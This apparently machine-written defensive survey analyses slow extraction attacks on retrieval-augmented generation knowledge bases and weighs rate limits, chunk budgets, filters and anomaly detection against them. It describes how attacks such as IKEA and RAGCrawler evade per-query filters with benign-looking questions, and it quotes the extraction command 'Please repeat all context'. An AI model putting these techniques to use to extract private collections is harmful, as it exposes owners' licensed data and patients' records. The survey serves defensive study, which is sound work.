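# Detecting slow extraction of RAG knowledge bases: rate limits, query-set anomaly detection and semantic drift monitoring

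## What RAG extraction is and what an operator can observe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that the system fetches for each query. The documents come from a knowledge base that is often private, such as a vendor's support tickets, a law firm's contracts or a clinic's correspondence with patients. In RAG extraction, someone with no right to this collection recovers all or much of it using only queries. Slow extraction takes hundreds or thousands of queries, none of which needs to look odd. To catch it, an operator has to compare each client's queries over time, which depends first on what the operator records.

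### From a question to an answer

The motivating example in *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a paid troubleshooting assistant that draws on a software vendor's private tickets and internal resolution notes. Suppose a customer of such a service types, "Replication stopped after last night's upgrade. How do I restart it?"

Before the customer arrives, the system cuts every document into chunks, the passages it will later retrieve. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation of a commercial retrieval service, lists a default chunk length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between consecutive chunks. A 4,000-token resolution guide therefore becomes nine chunks, and most of its tokens appear in two chunks each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers or more. Texts with similar meanings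 get vectors that point in similar directions.

When the question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system compares that vector with every stored one by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Here E(q) is the query's vector and E(d) is the chunk's. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. A query and a chunk can score well without sharing words. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 0.65 against a sentence about the first lunar landing that shares no words with it, and 0.28 against a sentence about eating a moon cake. The replication question can likewise retrieve a ticket headed "standby node out of sync after version change".

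The system keeps the K chunks with the highest scores. OpenAI's service returns 10 by default and at most 50. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders these chunks and passes on only the best few. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 16 chunks and kept 4 in one of its test set-ups. Suppose the four chunks kept here are two tickets about stalled replication, an internal note on the upgrade and a stray passage about storage quotas. The system places them in the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes an answer telling the customer to stop the standby node, clear its queue and restart it. Only the four chunks in the prompt can leak into the answer, so only they are worth counting as retrieved. They may not all leak, and in this example nothing from the passage on storage quotas appears in the answer.

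Real pipelines are often more complicated. OpenAI's file-search tool for assistants rewrites the user's query before searching and splits complex queries into several parallel searches. One question can therefore produce several retrievals, with search texts that the client never typed.

### Extraction by command and by ordinary question

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attacking query into two parts. The first contains information that steers the retriever towards some region of the knowledge base. The second tells the language model to reproduce whatever the retriever has found, and its crudest form is "Please repeat all context." An attacker attempting verbatim extraction uses both parts to obtain the stored text itself.

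In benign-query extraction, the attacker uses no extraction command and instead asks questions a customer might ask, saves each answer, and moves on to a neighbouring subject. Yao and colleagues call this the implicit regime. Their attack, RAGCrawler, works this way, as does IKEA, by Wang and colleagues. The attacker collects paraphrases and fragments rather than a full copy, but these can be enough to build a substitute for the original service by loading them into a new knowledge base and attaching an off-the-shelf language model.

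Both groups treat the attacker as a normal user who sends queries, receives final answers and can store them. The service reveals no similarity scores or document identifiers. In their main experiments, both let the attacker know the broad topic of the collection, since a product page would usually disclose it. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), which describes a verbatim attack, assumes the attacker does not know even the topic. It also points out that an attacker who does not know the size of the knowledge base cannot measure what share of it they have taken, which holds for benign queries too. These assumptions fit a plain chat window, but an assistant that cites its sources reveals more, because a client who can read ticket numbers can also count them.

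Operators have three reasons to care about extraction. The first is the cost of building the collection. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of $120 million for Cyc, $10 million for YAGO and $5.1 million for DBpedia. These are very large general collections of machine-readable facts, so the figures show that curation can be expensive but are little help in estimating the cost of an ordinary support archive. The second reason is copyright and licensing. Yao and colleagues list rehosting the service, undercutting its subscriptions and breaching licence or trade-secret terms among the uses of a stolen collection. The third is privacy. Qi and colleagues test on medical consultations and Enron's corporate emails, where one leaked passage can hurt someone. Monitoring clients over many queries suits the commercial harms better, because those grow with the share of the collection taken. A single query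 can expose a medical record, so an alarm after two hundred queries may come too late.

### What the logs contain

The operator runs the whole pipeline and can record every step of it. The attacker has only the two ends of their own conversations.

| Item | Operator | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Client identity (account, API key, organisation, network address) | For all clients | Own accounts only |
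| Time of each query | For all clients | Own queries only |
| Query text and answer | For all clients | Own queries only |
| Query embedding | Yes | Only an imitation, from another embedding model |
| Identifiers and scores of retrieved chunks | Yes | No |
| Size of the knowledge base | Yes | No |

Two of these asymmetries matter most for detection. The operator can see exactly which chunks the system has retrieved for a client, while the attacker has to infer this from the wording of the answers. The operator can also see what normal use looks like from other clients' traffic, which an attacker trying to blend in has to guess.

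An operator may not have kept these records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared vocabulary for software logs from an open-source project, has fields for a conversation identifier, the text used for retrieval, the retrieved documents with an identifier and score for each, and the messages going into and out of the model. The query text, documents and messages are all opt-in, so a default installation doesn't record the retrieved documents, which an operator needs to compute how much of the collection a client has covered. The retrieval fields don't include an account identifier, and the fields for embedding calls include the model and the vector's length but not the vector itself. An operator therefore has to add the account from the login system, and either store the embedding separately or recompute it later.

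OpenTelemetry warns that query text may contain sensitive information and that messages are likely to. A log kept to protect the knowledge base therefore becomes a second private collection, made up of customers' questions, and pressure to delete it early makes slow extraction harder to detect. An operator could compromise by deleting the text soon and keeping only client, time and chunk identifiers for longer. Those records are enough to count distinct chunks but not to study the wording or meaning of queries, and identifiers alone can still reveal what a person asked about.

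### Why checking single queries is not enough

A filter that examines each query on its own cannot distinguish 300 customers who each ask one question about a different fault from one client who asks the same 300 questions over a month. The queries are identical, so the filter must return the same 300 verdicts. The two cases differ only in who asked, and the operator must group the queries by client to see this.

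This argument rests on how such filters work, and it holds however good the filter is. There is still strong evidence that filters work against verbatim extraction. A set of input checks that Wang and colleagues set up stopped all three command-based attacks they tried, while IKEA's questions passed almost unhindered.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between attacks on a target fixed in advance and attacks that try to recover as much unknown content as possible through repeated queries. It argues that defending against the second kind requires looking across queries. Of the 56 defence papers in its selection, two address such attacks. One gathers evidence across a sequence of queries, and the other replaces the private collection with a synthetic one. Direct evidence on monitoring clients is therefore thin, though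 the count only suggests neglect, because the selection is curated and stops at the end of April 2026.

### Measuring extraction and detection

Coverage is the share of all chunks in the knowledge base that a client's queries have retrieved at least once. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, if D is the knowledge base and Dₖ(qₜ) the set of chunks retrieved for query number t, then after B queries

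coverage = |Dₖ(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Dₖ(q_B)| / |D|

The union sign means that a chunk retrieved five times counts once. Suppose the support assistant has 1,000 chunks and passes four to the model for each query. The customer with the replication fault asks three questions. The first retrieves chunks 12, 13, 40 and 77, the second retrieves 12, 13, 41 and 90, and the third retrieves 12, 40, 41 and 95. Together they retrieve seven different chunks, so coverage is 0.7%.

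The novelty rate is the share of the chunks retrieved for a client that the client had not retrieved before. The customer's three questions retrieved twelve chunks, seven of them new, so the novelty rate is 7/12, or 58%. Three questions about unrelated subjects might have retrieved twelve new chunks, a rate of 100%. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, extraction efficiency, which is the number of unique extracted documents divided by the product of the number of queries and the number of documents retrieved per query. A client's first query is always 100% novel, so the novelty rate means little until the client has some query history.

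The two quantities are tied together. With K chunks per query and N chunks in the knowledge base,

coverage = novelty rate × number of queries × K / N

In the example, 0.58 × 3 × 4 / 1,000 gives the same 0.7%. Extracting half of this knowledge base would take at least 125 queries if every result were new, and about 214 if the share of new results stayed at 58%.

Coverage can overstate what has leaked because it counts passages that never reached the answer, such as the one on storage quotas. It can also understate the leak when chunks overlap. For example, the five odd-numbered chunks of the nine-chunk guide described earlier contain the guide's entire text, but they amount to only 56% coverage.

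Evaluating a detector also requires its true positive rate, which is the share of extraction it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of honest use it flags. If a detector flags 8 of 10 extracting clients and 4 of 200 honest ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%. These rates can be calculated over clients or over queries, and the choice matters a good deal. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest queries and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one query from 95% of the honest clients who ask 300. Adding up the alarms from a single-query filter is therefore a poor way to judge a client's long history.

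Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to act. Lowering the threshold catches more extraction but also flags more honest clients. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen extracting client scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. For example, if three extracting clients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the extracting client scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every extracting client scores higher than every honest one.

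Despite the AUC of 0.83, an operator in this example who refuses to flag any honest client must set the threshold above 0.7 and will catch only one extractor in three. A service with many paying customers has to keep its false positive rate very low. Wang and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% and 10% alongside the AUC, and these figures are more useful to an operator.

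### Watching the clients or changing the answers

Three defences use the client's history. A rate limit caps the number of queries a client may make in a period, and a stricter version, the distinct-chunk budget, caps the number of different chunks those queries may retrieve. Query-set anomaly detection compares a client's queries, as a set or a sequence, with normal use. Semantic drift monitoring uses text embeddings or the model's internal activations to track how the meaning of the queries changes, and looks for changes that someone trying to solve a problem would be unlikely to produce.

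An alternative to policing clients is to change what the service returns. The defences that Qi and colleagues benchmark include a minimum similarity score, below which the system withholds a chunk even if it ranks among the top K, and an instruction to summarise the retrieved text down to what the question requires. With these defences, the operator need not identify clients or decide which are honest. The drawback is that they affect everyone's answers. Qi and colleagues point out that a threshold that is too strict also excludes moderately relevant material that an honest customer could have used.

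## What slow extraction takes and what trace it leaves

The first automated attacks on RAG knowledge bases were easy to spot. RAG-Thief, DGEA and Pirates of the RAG, all from 2024, attempt verbatim extraction, and DGEA's queries also contain strings of gibberish. The three choose where to search next in different ways, but operators see the same two signs: the query contains an instruction that a customer would be unlikely to type, and the answer copies stored passages, often nearly word for word.

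### Attacks that command the system to repeat its text

Wang and colleagues ran each of these attacks for 256 queries against five collections. On HealthCareMagic, a set of patients' questions with doctors' replies, DGEA got a usable answer to 90% of its queries when there were no defences. Those answers scored 0.96 for word overlap with a retrieved document, where 1 is an exact copy. The researchers then combined three input checks: a model that judges the intent behind a query, a keyword filter, and a standing instruction to the language model to ignore malicious commands. With these in place, the yield of all three attacks fell to zero on all five collections. The checks also made the system slightly worse in ordinary use. On a collection about Pokémon, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.94 to 0.92, and the similarity of its free-form answers to the reference answers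 fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

Filtering the answers worked less well. Wang and colleagues blocked any answer whose word overlap with a retrieved document reached 0.5. On HealthCareMagic, this cut DGEA's success rate from 90% of queries to 5%, but RAG-Thief's rose from 48% to 59%, possibly by chance. On a collection of legal contracts, 91% of DGEA's queries still succeeded, probably because an answer can copy a sizeable part of a long contract and still overlap little with the whole contract.

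Some filters are less successful than the input checks. SNAPRAG, the 2026 attack by Coşğun and colleagues, still ends every query with an open command to copy the retrieved text. They tested it against Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, which checked both the full prompt and the answer. On an assistant with 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the guard blocked 816 of 2,000 queries (40.8%), but the attack still recovered 50.7% of the passages, compared with 68.5% without the guard. (A passage counted as recovered if its word overlap with a stolen chunk exceeded 0.5.) On four other assistants, the guard blocked between 1.2% and 16.7% of queries, and the attack recovered between 58.0% and 96.3% of the collection.

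Llama Guard screens for harmful content, not extraction commands. It labelled 405 of the 816 blocked queries "Hate" and only 142 "Intellectual Property". On a biomedical collection, it labelled 248 of 311 unsafe queries "Specialized Advice". Because the guard's input included the retrieved passages as well as the query, Coşğun and colleagues think it was partly responding to the passages' subject matter. If so, it would also block some queries from honest clients who retrieved the same passages. Coşğun and colleagues did not test SNAPRAG against checks like those of Wang and colleagues, but a keyword filter can catch the fixed command that ends every SNAPRAG query. Llama Guard's failure to stop SNAPRAG is therefore compatible with the finding that filters aimed at extraction commands stopped the attacks that use them.

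Verbatim extraction also shows in the length of the answers, because the model has to write out the text it retrieved. SNAPRAG took 209 queries to recover half of a collection of research papers on COVID-19, and the model produced about 681,000 tokens, or roughly 3,300 per answer. On the other four collections, answers averaged between 1,000 and 2,500 tokens.

### What IKEA's efficiency score measures

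Benign-query extraction leaves neither of these traces. IKEA's extraction efficiency on HealthCareMagic was 0.87 with no defence and 0.88 with the three input checks on.

Efficiency is the share of the K places per query that held a new chunk, not counting chunks from queries that got no real answer. It ignores the size of the collection, so it does not measure coverage. The table below converts the undefended efficiencies into coverage. It assumes one chunk per dataset row and four chunks per query, the setting Wang and colleagues give for a related test.

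| Collection | Rows | Efficiency, no defence | Efficiency, input checks | Chunks reached (no defence) | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 112,000 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 891 | 0.8% |
| Harry Potter questions | 26,000 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 686 | 2.6% |
| Pokémon | 1,270 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 625 | 49% |
| NQ-Corpus (open-domain) | 5,330,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 666 | 0.01% |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 594 | 4.2% |

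Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that IKEA extracts "over 91% of text chunks" with a 96% success rate. Those figures match one entry in their full results, an efficiency of 0.91 and a success rate of 0.96 on HealthCareMagic with a different embedding model. That efficiency amounts to about 930 chunks, or 0.8% of the rows. Even if the system had passed on all 16 chunks it first retrieved for each query, the total would be about 3,700, or 3.3%. The small Pokémon collection is the only one where 256 queries could have extracted close to half of the chunks.

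The score is still useful to a defender because it is a lower bound on the novelty rate. The operator would count the same new chunks, plus any that the system retrieved for questions it then declined to answer. On HealthCareMagic, at least 87% of the chunks retrieved for this client were therefore new to it, even over 256 queries. When Wang and colleagues had a language model think up questions on the topic without IKEA's steering, efficiency on the same collection was 0.45, although the system answered 97% of the questions. So the steering that makes IKEA efficient also raises its novelty rate, which the operator can compute. Wang and colleagues give no comparable figure for honest clients.

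### How many queries it takes to cover a collection

To measure coverage, Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 documents from each of four collections, let the system retrieve 10 per query, and gave each attack 1,000 queries. Averaged over the four collections and four language models, RAGCrawler covered 66.8% of the documents, IKEA 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%. RAGCrawler's best result was 84.4%, on a collection of consumer-health literature.

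This generous budget gave the attacks 10,000 places for 1,000 documents, so a perfect attacker could have finished in 100 queries. It also made the novelty rate much lower. RAGCrawler's 668 documents filled only 6.7% of the places and IKEA's 461 filled 4.6%, whereas on HealthCareMagic, which has 112,000 rows, IKEA had filled 87% of the places with new material. A novelty rate therefore means little without the size of the collection and the number of queries so far, and an operator can't reuse an alarm threshold from someone else's system.

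Yao and colleagues also let the attacks run for up to 5,000 queries against one of the language models, and recorded when each reached a given coverage:

| Collection | RAGCrawler: queries to 70% | RAGCrawler: queries to 90% | IKEA: queries to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 4,040 | Not reached (72.5% at the end) | Not reached (19.6%) |
| SciDocs | 1,163 | 3,330 | Not reached (56.0%) |
| NFCorpus | 595 | 1,753 | Not reached (64.0%) |
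| Healthcare | 568 | 2,434 | 1,231 |

RAGCrawler took longer to go from 70% to 90% coverage than to reach 70%, because more and more of its queries retrieved documents it had already seen. IKEA stalled earlier. On TREC-COVID it had covered 16.1% after 1,000 queries, and another 4,000 added only about 35 documents. An attacker of this sort extracts most of its documents early and then leaves thousands of queries in the logs that retrieve almost nothing new, so an alarm that needs a long history may go off too late to prevent most of the loss.

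The operator's settings greatly affect these figures. On TREC-COVID, raising the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 20 increased RAGCrawler's coverage from about 28% to over 60%. Replacing one embedding model with another increased it from 49.4% to 76.5%. Rewriting each query before the search helped the attackers. RAG-Thief's mean coverage rose from about 15% to 57.9%, because the rewriting removed the conspicuous command and left a usable question. RAGCrawler's rose from 69% to 74.1%.

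Checking queries one at a time worked no better against RAGCrawler than against IKEA. Yao and colleagues used a language model to look for suspicious intent, and it flagged 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. They do not report how often it flagged honest questions. If the rate was similar, a flag would not help distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the averages suggest. Coşğun and colleagues reran RAG-Thief on two set-ups modelled on those of Yao and colleagues and found coverage of 86.2% on TREC-COVID and 78.7% on SciDocs, compared with 13.1% and 5.3% in the original tests with the same language model. RAGCrawler's coverage also rose, from 49.4% to 73.4% on TREC-COVID and from 66.1% to 84.1% on SciDocs. The two groups used different implementations of RAG-Thief and different rules for counting a query as successful, and each was testing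 its own attack alongside its rivals'. An operator planning for the worst case should use the higher figures.

None of this takes much time or money. IKEA's 256 queries on the Pokémon collection took 87 minutes, about one every 20 seconds. SNAPRAG needed roughly a day to recover half of each 1,000-passage collection, based on the average times that Coşğun and colleagues report. Yao and colleagues put RAGCrawler's own model costs at $0.33 to $0.53 per collection, on top of whatever the service charges, and they cite $20 per 1,000 requests as a commercial price. But the pace in these experiments is a poor guide to what an operator will see, because the researchers had no reason to wait between queries. An attacker who spreads 256 questions over a month pays nothing extra unless the service charges for the account.

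### The pattern across queries

Yao and colleagues, who built RAGCrawler, plotted the documents that each attack retrieved on a map of one collection, with documents of similar meaning close together. RAG-Thief's follow a narrow path that drifts away from the centre of the collection, IKEA's form a few dense clusters, and RAGCrawler's spread widely over the whole map. Because they chose this single collection as an illustration, operators can use the map for ideas about what to look for, but not to estimate how often they would find it.

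The queries drift off topic because each one follows from the last answer. In their example of a troubleshooting assistant, an answer attributes a fault to an outside software package, and the next query is about that package, which the knowledge base doesn't cover. An operator should then see similarity scores fall and "I don't know" answers increase.

IKEA asks about neighbouring subjects until the answers start to repeat and then jumps elsewhere, so its queries should appear in the log as runs of related questions with breaks between them. The size of the collection probably explains how it still reaches a novelty rate of 87%. Among 112,000 consultations, one group of neighbouring subjects can hold hundreds of documents that the client hasn't seen, whereas in a sample of 1,000 the client would soon run out of new ones.

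RAGCrawler records what it has extracted about each subject and generates questions to fill the gaps. If it has the fixes for a replication fault and a login fault but not for a storage fault, it requests the storage fix. It also discards questions that closely resemble earlier ones, so searching for repeated wording would probably miss it. The same sort of question put to one subject after another should still be visible. A customer usually wants the fix for the fault they have, while RAGCrawler goes on to collect the others. This is an inference from how the attack works, and Yao and colleagues did not test a detector based on it.

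Failed questions are another possible sign. Between 6% and 31% of IKEA's queries got no useful answer in the undefended tests, depending on the collection, because an attacker who can't see the documents has to guess what they contain. Honest customers also ask about things that a knowledge base lacks, so the share of failed questions alone would be weak evidence of an attack. An IKEA attacker who doesn't know the collection's topic has to begin with broad questions on unrelated subjects, which ought to stand out in a specialised service. On HealthCareMagic, with the input checks on, having to work out the topic lowered IKEA's efficiency only from 0.88 to 0.83.

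### Whether paraphrases amount to theft

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm these attacks do. The CanaryRAG paper, which proposes a defence that plants marker strings in retrieved text, argues that the output of benign-query attacks is too unfaithful to the stored documents to count as reconstruction. If this is right, an operator could block verbatim extraction and worry much less about other extraction.

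On HealthCareMagic, IKEA's answers scored 0.28 for word overlap with the retrieved documents, compared with 0.96 for DGEA's. In the reruns by Coşğun and colleagues, RAGCrawler covered between 38.4% and 84.1% of each of five collections but never recovered more than 1.0% of the chunks word for word.

The attacks look more successful when answers are compared by meaning, but part of the similarity comes from being on topic. On HealthCareMagic, the answers IKEA obtained had a similarity of 0.71 to the retrieved documents. When Wang and colleagues put the same 256 questions to the same language model without a knowledge base, its answers still scored 0.58. On Pokémon, the scores were 0.66 with retrieval and 0.58 without. But word overlap was at least twice as high with retrieval as without it on all three collections they checked (0.28 against 0.11 on HealthCareMagic), so the answers do contain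 some content specific to the documents.

To show what an attacker can build, Wang and colleagues loaded the results of 512 IKEA queries on the Pokémon collection into a new RAG system, which answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. They chose Pokémon because language models know little about it. Substitutes built from what RAG-Thief and DGEA extracted under the same input checks answered no questions correctly.

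The substitute's 43% can be compared only roughly, at best, with the 94% reported elsewhere in the paper for the original Pokémon system, because the two figures probably come from different tests. In the same results as the 94%, the original HealthCareMagic system scores only 34%, yet in another experiment, answers based on text that IKEA had extracted from HealthCareMagic score 93%. A partial paraphrase should not be nearly three times as accurate as its source, so the questions or the scoring must have differed.

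Wang and colleagues gave the original HealthCareMagic system and its substitutes the same task, naming a condition from a description of symptoms. The original was right 41% of the time and the IKEA substitute 38%, while substitutes built from the three older attacks scored between 5% and 17%. This is good evidence that paraphrased answers can be useful, but weaker evidence that IKEA had taken the collection, since 512 queries with four chunks each could reach less than 2% of it. The task evidently needs only a small part of the collection, which would be enough for an attacker who wanted a symptom checker.

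Substitutes do worse on questions that range over a whole collection. Yao and colleagues built substitutes from RAGCrawler's results on three collections, and these answered between 38.1% and 52.6% of the test questions. A question counted as answered if the system did not decline it. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, the IKEA substitute answered 1.8%, although IKEA had covered 51.3% of the documents. Yao and colleagues attribute this to IKEA concentrating on a limited region. Another possible reason is that coverage also counts documents whose content never appeared in the answers.

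CanaryRAG is therefore right that these attacks do not reproduce the documents, but they can still do harm. A paraphrase is of little use to someone who wants to republish licensed text, but it can be enough for a narrow competing service, and an accurate paraphrase of a patient's consultation discloses the diagnosis as surely as a copy would. An operator can't determine from coverage which of these cases applies, because two clients who have covered the same share of a knowledge base may have obtained very different amounts of usable material.

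## The case for limiting how much each client may ask

All of these attacks need queries, and a rate limit applies to every query, so an attacker can't get round it by asking more natural questions. The operator doesn't have to model normal behaviour or guess at anyone's motives. An operator who knows the size of the collection can also use the cap to calculate the most that any one client could have retrieved by a given date.

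### How a rate limit counts

The simplest design is a fixed window. The system counts each client's queries, refuses more once the count reaches the cap, and resets the count at a set time such as midnight. With a cap of 100 a day, a client can ask 100 questions just before midnight and another 100 just after. A sliding window prevents this by storing the time of each query and counting those from the last 24 hours.

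A token bucket is designed to allow bursts. The bucket might hold up to 300 tokens, each a permit for one query, and gain 100 a day. A client with an empty bucket has to wait. A support engineer who has asked little for several days can ask 300 questions during an outage.

The choice of limiter hardly affects slow extraction, because only the long-run rate matters much. Over 30 days, the sliding window allows 3,000 queries, the fixed window at most 3,100 (a 30-day span can touch 31 calendar days), and this bucket at most 3,300. A per-minute limit mainly protects servers from overload and is almost useless here, since 60 queries a minute comes to 86,400 a day.

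The operator also has to decide what to count. Requests are the easiest to count, but a pipeline that splits one request into several searches may retrieve more chunks for it. This doesn't necessarily leak more if the system merges the results and keeps only the best few. When Yao and colleagues searched with three versions of every query and merged the rankings, RAGCrawler's mean coverage was 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for a single search.

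Limiting the number of tokens in answers slows verbatim extraction. A limit of 50,000 a day would permit 100 ordinary answers of 500 tokens but only 15 of the 3,300-token answers that SNAPRAG obtained from one collection. It would slow benign-query extraction no more than it would slow a customer. Limiting the tokens in questions is no better, because attackers' questions are short too. IKEA's questions averaged about 93 tokens on the Pokémon collection, based on the totals Wang and colleagues report.

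### What a cap guarantees

An appendix by Wang and colleagues gives the basic bound. With N chunks in the collection and K retrieved per query, one query can reveal at most K new chunks, and T queries at most TK. To cover a share α of the collection, TK must be at least αN, so

T ≥ αN / K

This holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It also means that a client limited to T queries can cover at most TK/N of the collection.

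An attacker could reach this minimum only by never retrieving the same chunk twice, which is hard without seeing the collection. For comparison, suppose that each query retrieves K chunks at random, so that every chunk has a chance of K/N. The chance that T queries all miss a given chunk is (1 − K/N)^T, and the expected coverage is one minus that. Setting the coverage to α and solving for T gives, when K is much smaller than N,

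T ≈ (N/K) ln(1/(1 − α))

The difference comes from repeats. Once the attacker has 70% of the collection, seven in ten randomly retrieved chunks are ones they already have. Wang and colleagues also show that independent random queries take even longer when some chunks are more likely to come up than others.

The table applies both formulas to a collection of 10,000 chunks, with K = 4 and a cap of 100 queries a day.

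| Coverage | Minimum queries | Days | Uniform random queries | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 2.5 | 263 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 12.5 | 1,733 | 17.3 |
| 70% | 1,750 | 17.5 | 3,010 | 30.1 |
| 90% | 2,250 | 22.5 | 5,756 | 57.6 |

Real attacks can need many more queries than either column shows. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, with 1,000 documents and K = 10, the formulas give 70 and about 120 queries for 70% coverage, but RAGCrawler needed between 568 and 4,040. It needed more than even the random formula predicts because no real attacker can draw documents uniformly. Some documents match many questions and others match almost none.

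The minimum number of queries is much more realistic early in an attack on a large collection. IKEA's 256 queries on HealthCareMagic reached about 891 chunks, which would have taken a perfect attacker 223 queries. An operator should therefore expect an attacker to extract the first few per cent of a large collection at close to the maximum speed and then slow down.

Wang and colleagues argue that IKEA can reach any coverage below 100% within a constant multiple of the minimum number of queries. Their proof assumes that each query on a subject keeps returning at least a fixed share of new chunks until that subject is nearly exhausted, but this is a large part of what they need to prove. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, IKEA failed to reach 70% coverage on three of the four collections after 5,000 queries, or 71 times the minimum. Either the assumption fails on those collections or the constant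 is too large for the guarantee to be of much use to an attacker.

### Collection size, retrieval depth and honest users

Rate limits protect large collections far better than small ones. If each query retrieves four rows (K = 4) and a client may send 100 queries a day, taking 70% of HealthCareMagic's 112,000 rows would require at least 19,600 queries, or 196 days. Taking the same share of the 1,270-row Pokémon collection would require at least 223 queries, or a little over two days. Many internal handbooks and product manuals are probably closer in size to the Pokémon collection.

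Halving K from 4 to 2 doubles every figure in the table above. Reaching 70% would then take at least 3,500 queries (35 days), or about 6,020 (60 days) at random. Experimental results differ on whether attackers would lose half their yield. Yao and colleagues found that raising K from 5 to 20 only slightly more than doubled RAGCrawler's coverage on TREC-COVID, because it already had many of the extra documents. By that measure, halving K would less than double the time an attacker needs.

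Wang and colleagues varied K between 1 and 8 and found that IKEA's extraction efficiency generally rose with it. The efficiency score is already divided by K, so halving K in their tests usually cut the number of new chunks by more than half. This may be because a language model given fewer passages declines more questions, which the score excludes. If so, lowering K would also mean more refusals for honest customers.

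The cap also restricts honest users. To keep any client from covering more than 10% of the collection in a month, the operator of the 10,000-chunk service must cap each client at 250 queries a month, or about eight a day. An occasional customer would never notice, but an engineer who asks 20 questions every working day would run out on the thirteenth working day. A cap of 100 a day would affect the engineer only during a major outage, but an attacker could extract the same 10% in two and a half days.

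A daily cap never stops a patient attacker, so most of its value is in delay. Delay gives the operator's other checks more queries to examine before the loss is large. It also adds to the attacker's subscription fees, and if the support archive changes weekly, some early answers may be out of date before the attacker finishes. However, an attacker with ten linked accounts gets ten allowances, which would cut the minimum time to reach 70% from 17.5 days to less than two.

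### Counting chunks instead of questions

A distinct-chunk budget limits coverage directly, whereas a query cap limits it only indirectly, by assuming the worst case in which every query returns K new chunks. If a client may retrieve at most M different chunks, coverage cannot exceed M/N, regardless of K or the number of questions the client asks.

With a budget of 500 distinct chunks in the 10,000-chunk service, no client can retrieve more than 5% of the knowledge base. To guarantee the same limit, a query cap would have to stop every client after 125 queries. Suppose the engineer asks 600 questions about one product, and only 15% of the retrieved chunks are new because the questions keep retrieving the same tickets. Those questions retrieve 2,400 chunks but only 360 different ones, so the engineer stays within the budget. A client with the 87% novelty rate that IKEA achieved on HealthCareMagic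 would exhaust it after 144 queries.

This is the best argument for the distinct-chunk budget, but the 15% is an assumption. If honest heavy users have novelty rates closer to IKEA's, the budget will block them almost as soon as a query cap would. This could easily happen to a new employee who is learning every part of a product.

To enforce the budget, the system checks the identifiers of the retrieved chunks before passing them to the language model. When a client has used up the budget, the system could still answer from chunks the client has already retrieved and withhold the rest, so that the engineer can keep working on a familiar fault.

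The operator should also keep the list of retrieved chunks when the allowance renews. If the system clears the list every month, honest clients use up their new allowance on chunks they have already retrieved, while an attacker who always seeks new chunks is unaffected. With a permanent list and an allowance of 500 new chunks a month, an attacker needs at least 14 months to retrieve 70% of the collection.

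Like coverage, both kinds of limit measure retrieval rather than the text the service discloses. Under a chunk budget, a client can ask ten questions about a single chunk and extract every detail while using up only one chunk of the budget. A query cap counts all ten questions, so combining a tight chunk budget with a loose query cap protects against more extraction than either limit alone.

### Charging more as the client learns more

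A hard cap of 100 queries, for example, places no restriction on a client's first 100 queries and blocks all later ones. An operator could instead require more computation per query as the client accumulates information. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes such a scheme to deter people from copying a machine-learning classifier by collecting its answers.

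Before a client can read an answer, their computer must solve a puzzle. The server sends a string of text, and the computer must find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole text begin with k zeros. A hash function turns any text into an unpredictable string of bits, so the computer can only try endings one after another. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing a single hash.

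The number of zeros depends on how much the client has learned so far. To estimate this, Dziedzic and colleagues have a group of models, all trained on the defender's data, vote on each query. If the models disagree, the answer counts as revealing more. The server adds up these estimates for each client, compares the total with what it would expect from a legitimate user, and sets the puzzle's difficulty accordingly. It needs to store only one number per client, but it must be able to identify which client sent each query.

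The experiments covered eight attacks on four datasets. Attackers' costs accumulated up to seven times faster than legitimate users' costs, and the puzzles multiplied attackers' computing work by up to 100 and legitimate users' by less than two. But the legitimate users were simulated, with queries drawn at random from the same kind of data the model was trained on, so real customers with unusual problems might look more like attackers.

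The voting method suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. For a RAG service, the natural substitute is the number of new chunks a client has retrieved. Computing puzzles may be too weak a penalty for slow extraction, though. Few honest customers would wait ten minutes for an answer, but if each query required a ten-minute puzzle, an attacker could make 1,750 queries with about 292 hours on one processor core. At five cents an hour, that costs less than $15.

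Charging more per request might work better. At the commercial rate of $20 per 1,000 requests that Yao and colleagues cite, 1,750 queries cost $35. Multiplying the rate by a hundred would raise that to $3,500, which might deter someone building a cheap imitation but not a competitor seeking a collection worth millions.

### Privacy budgets

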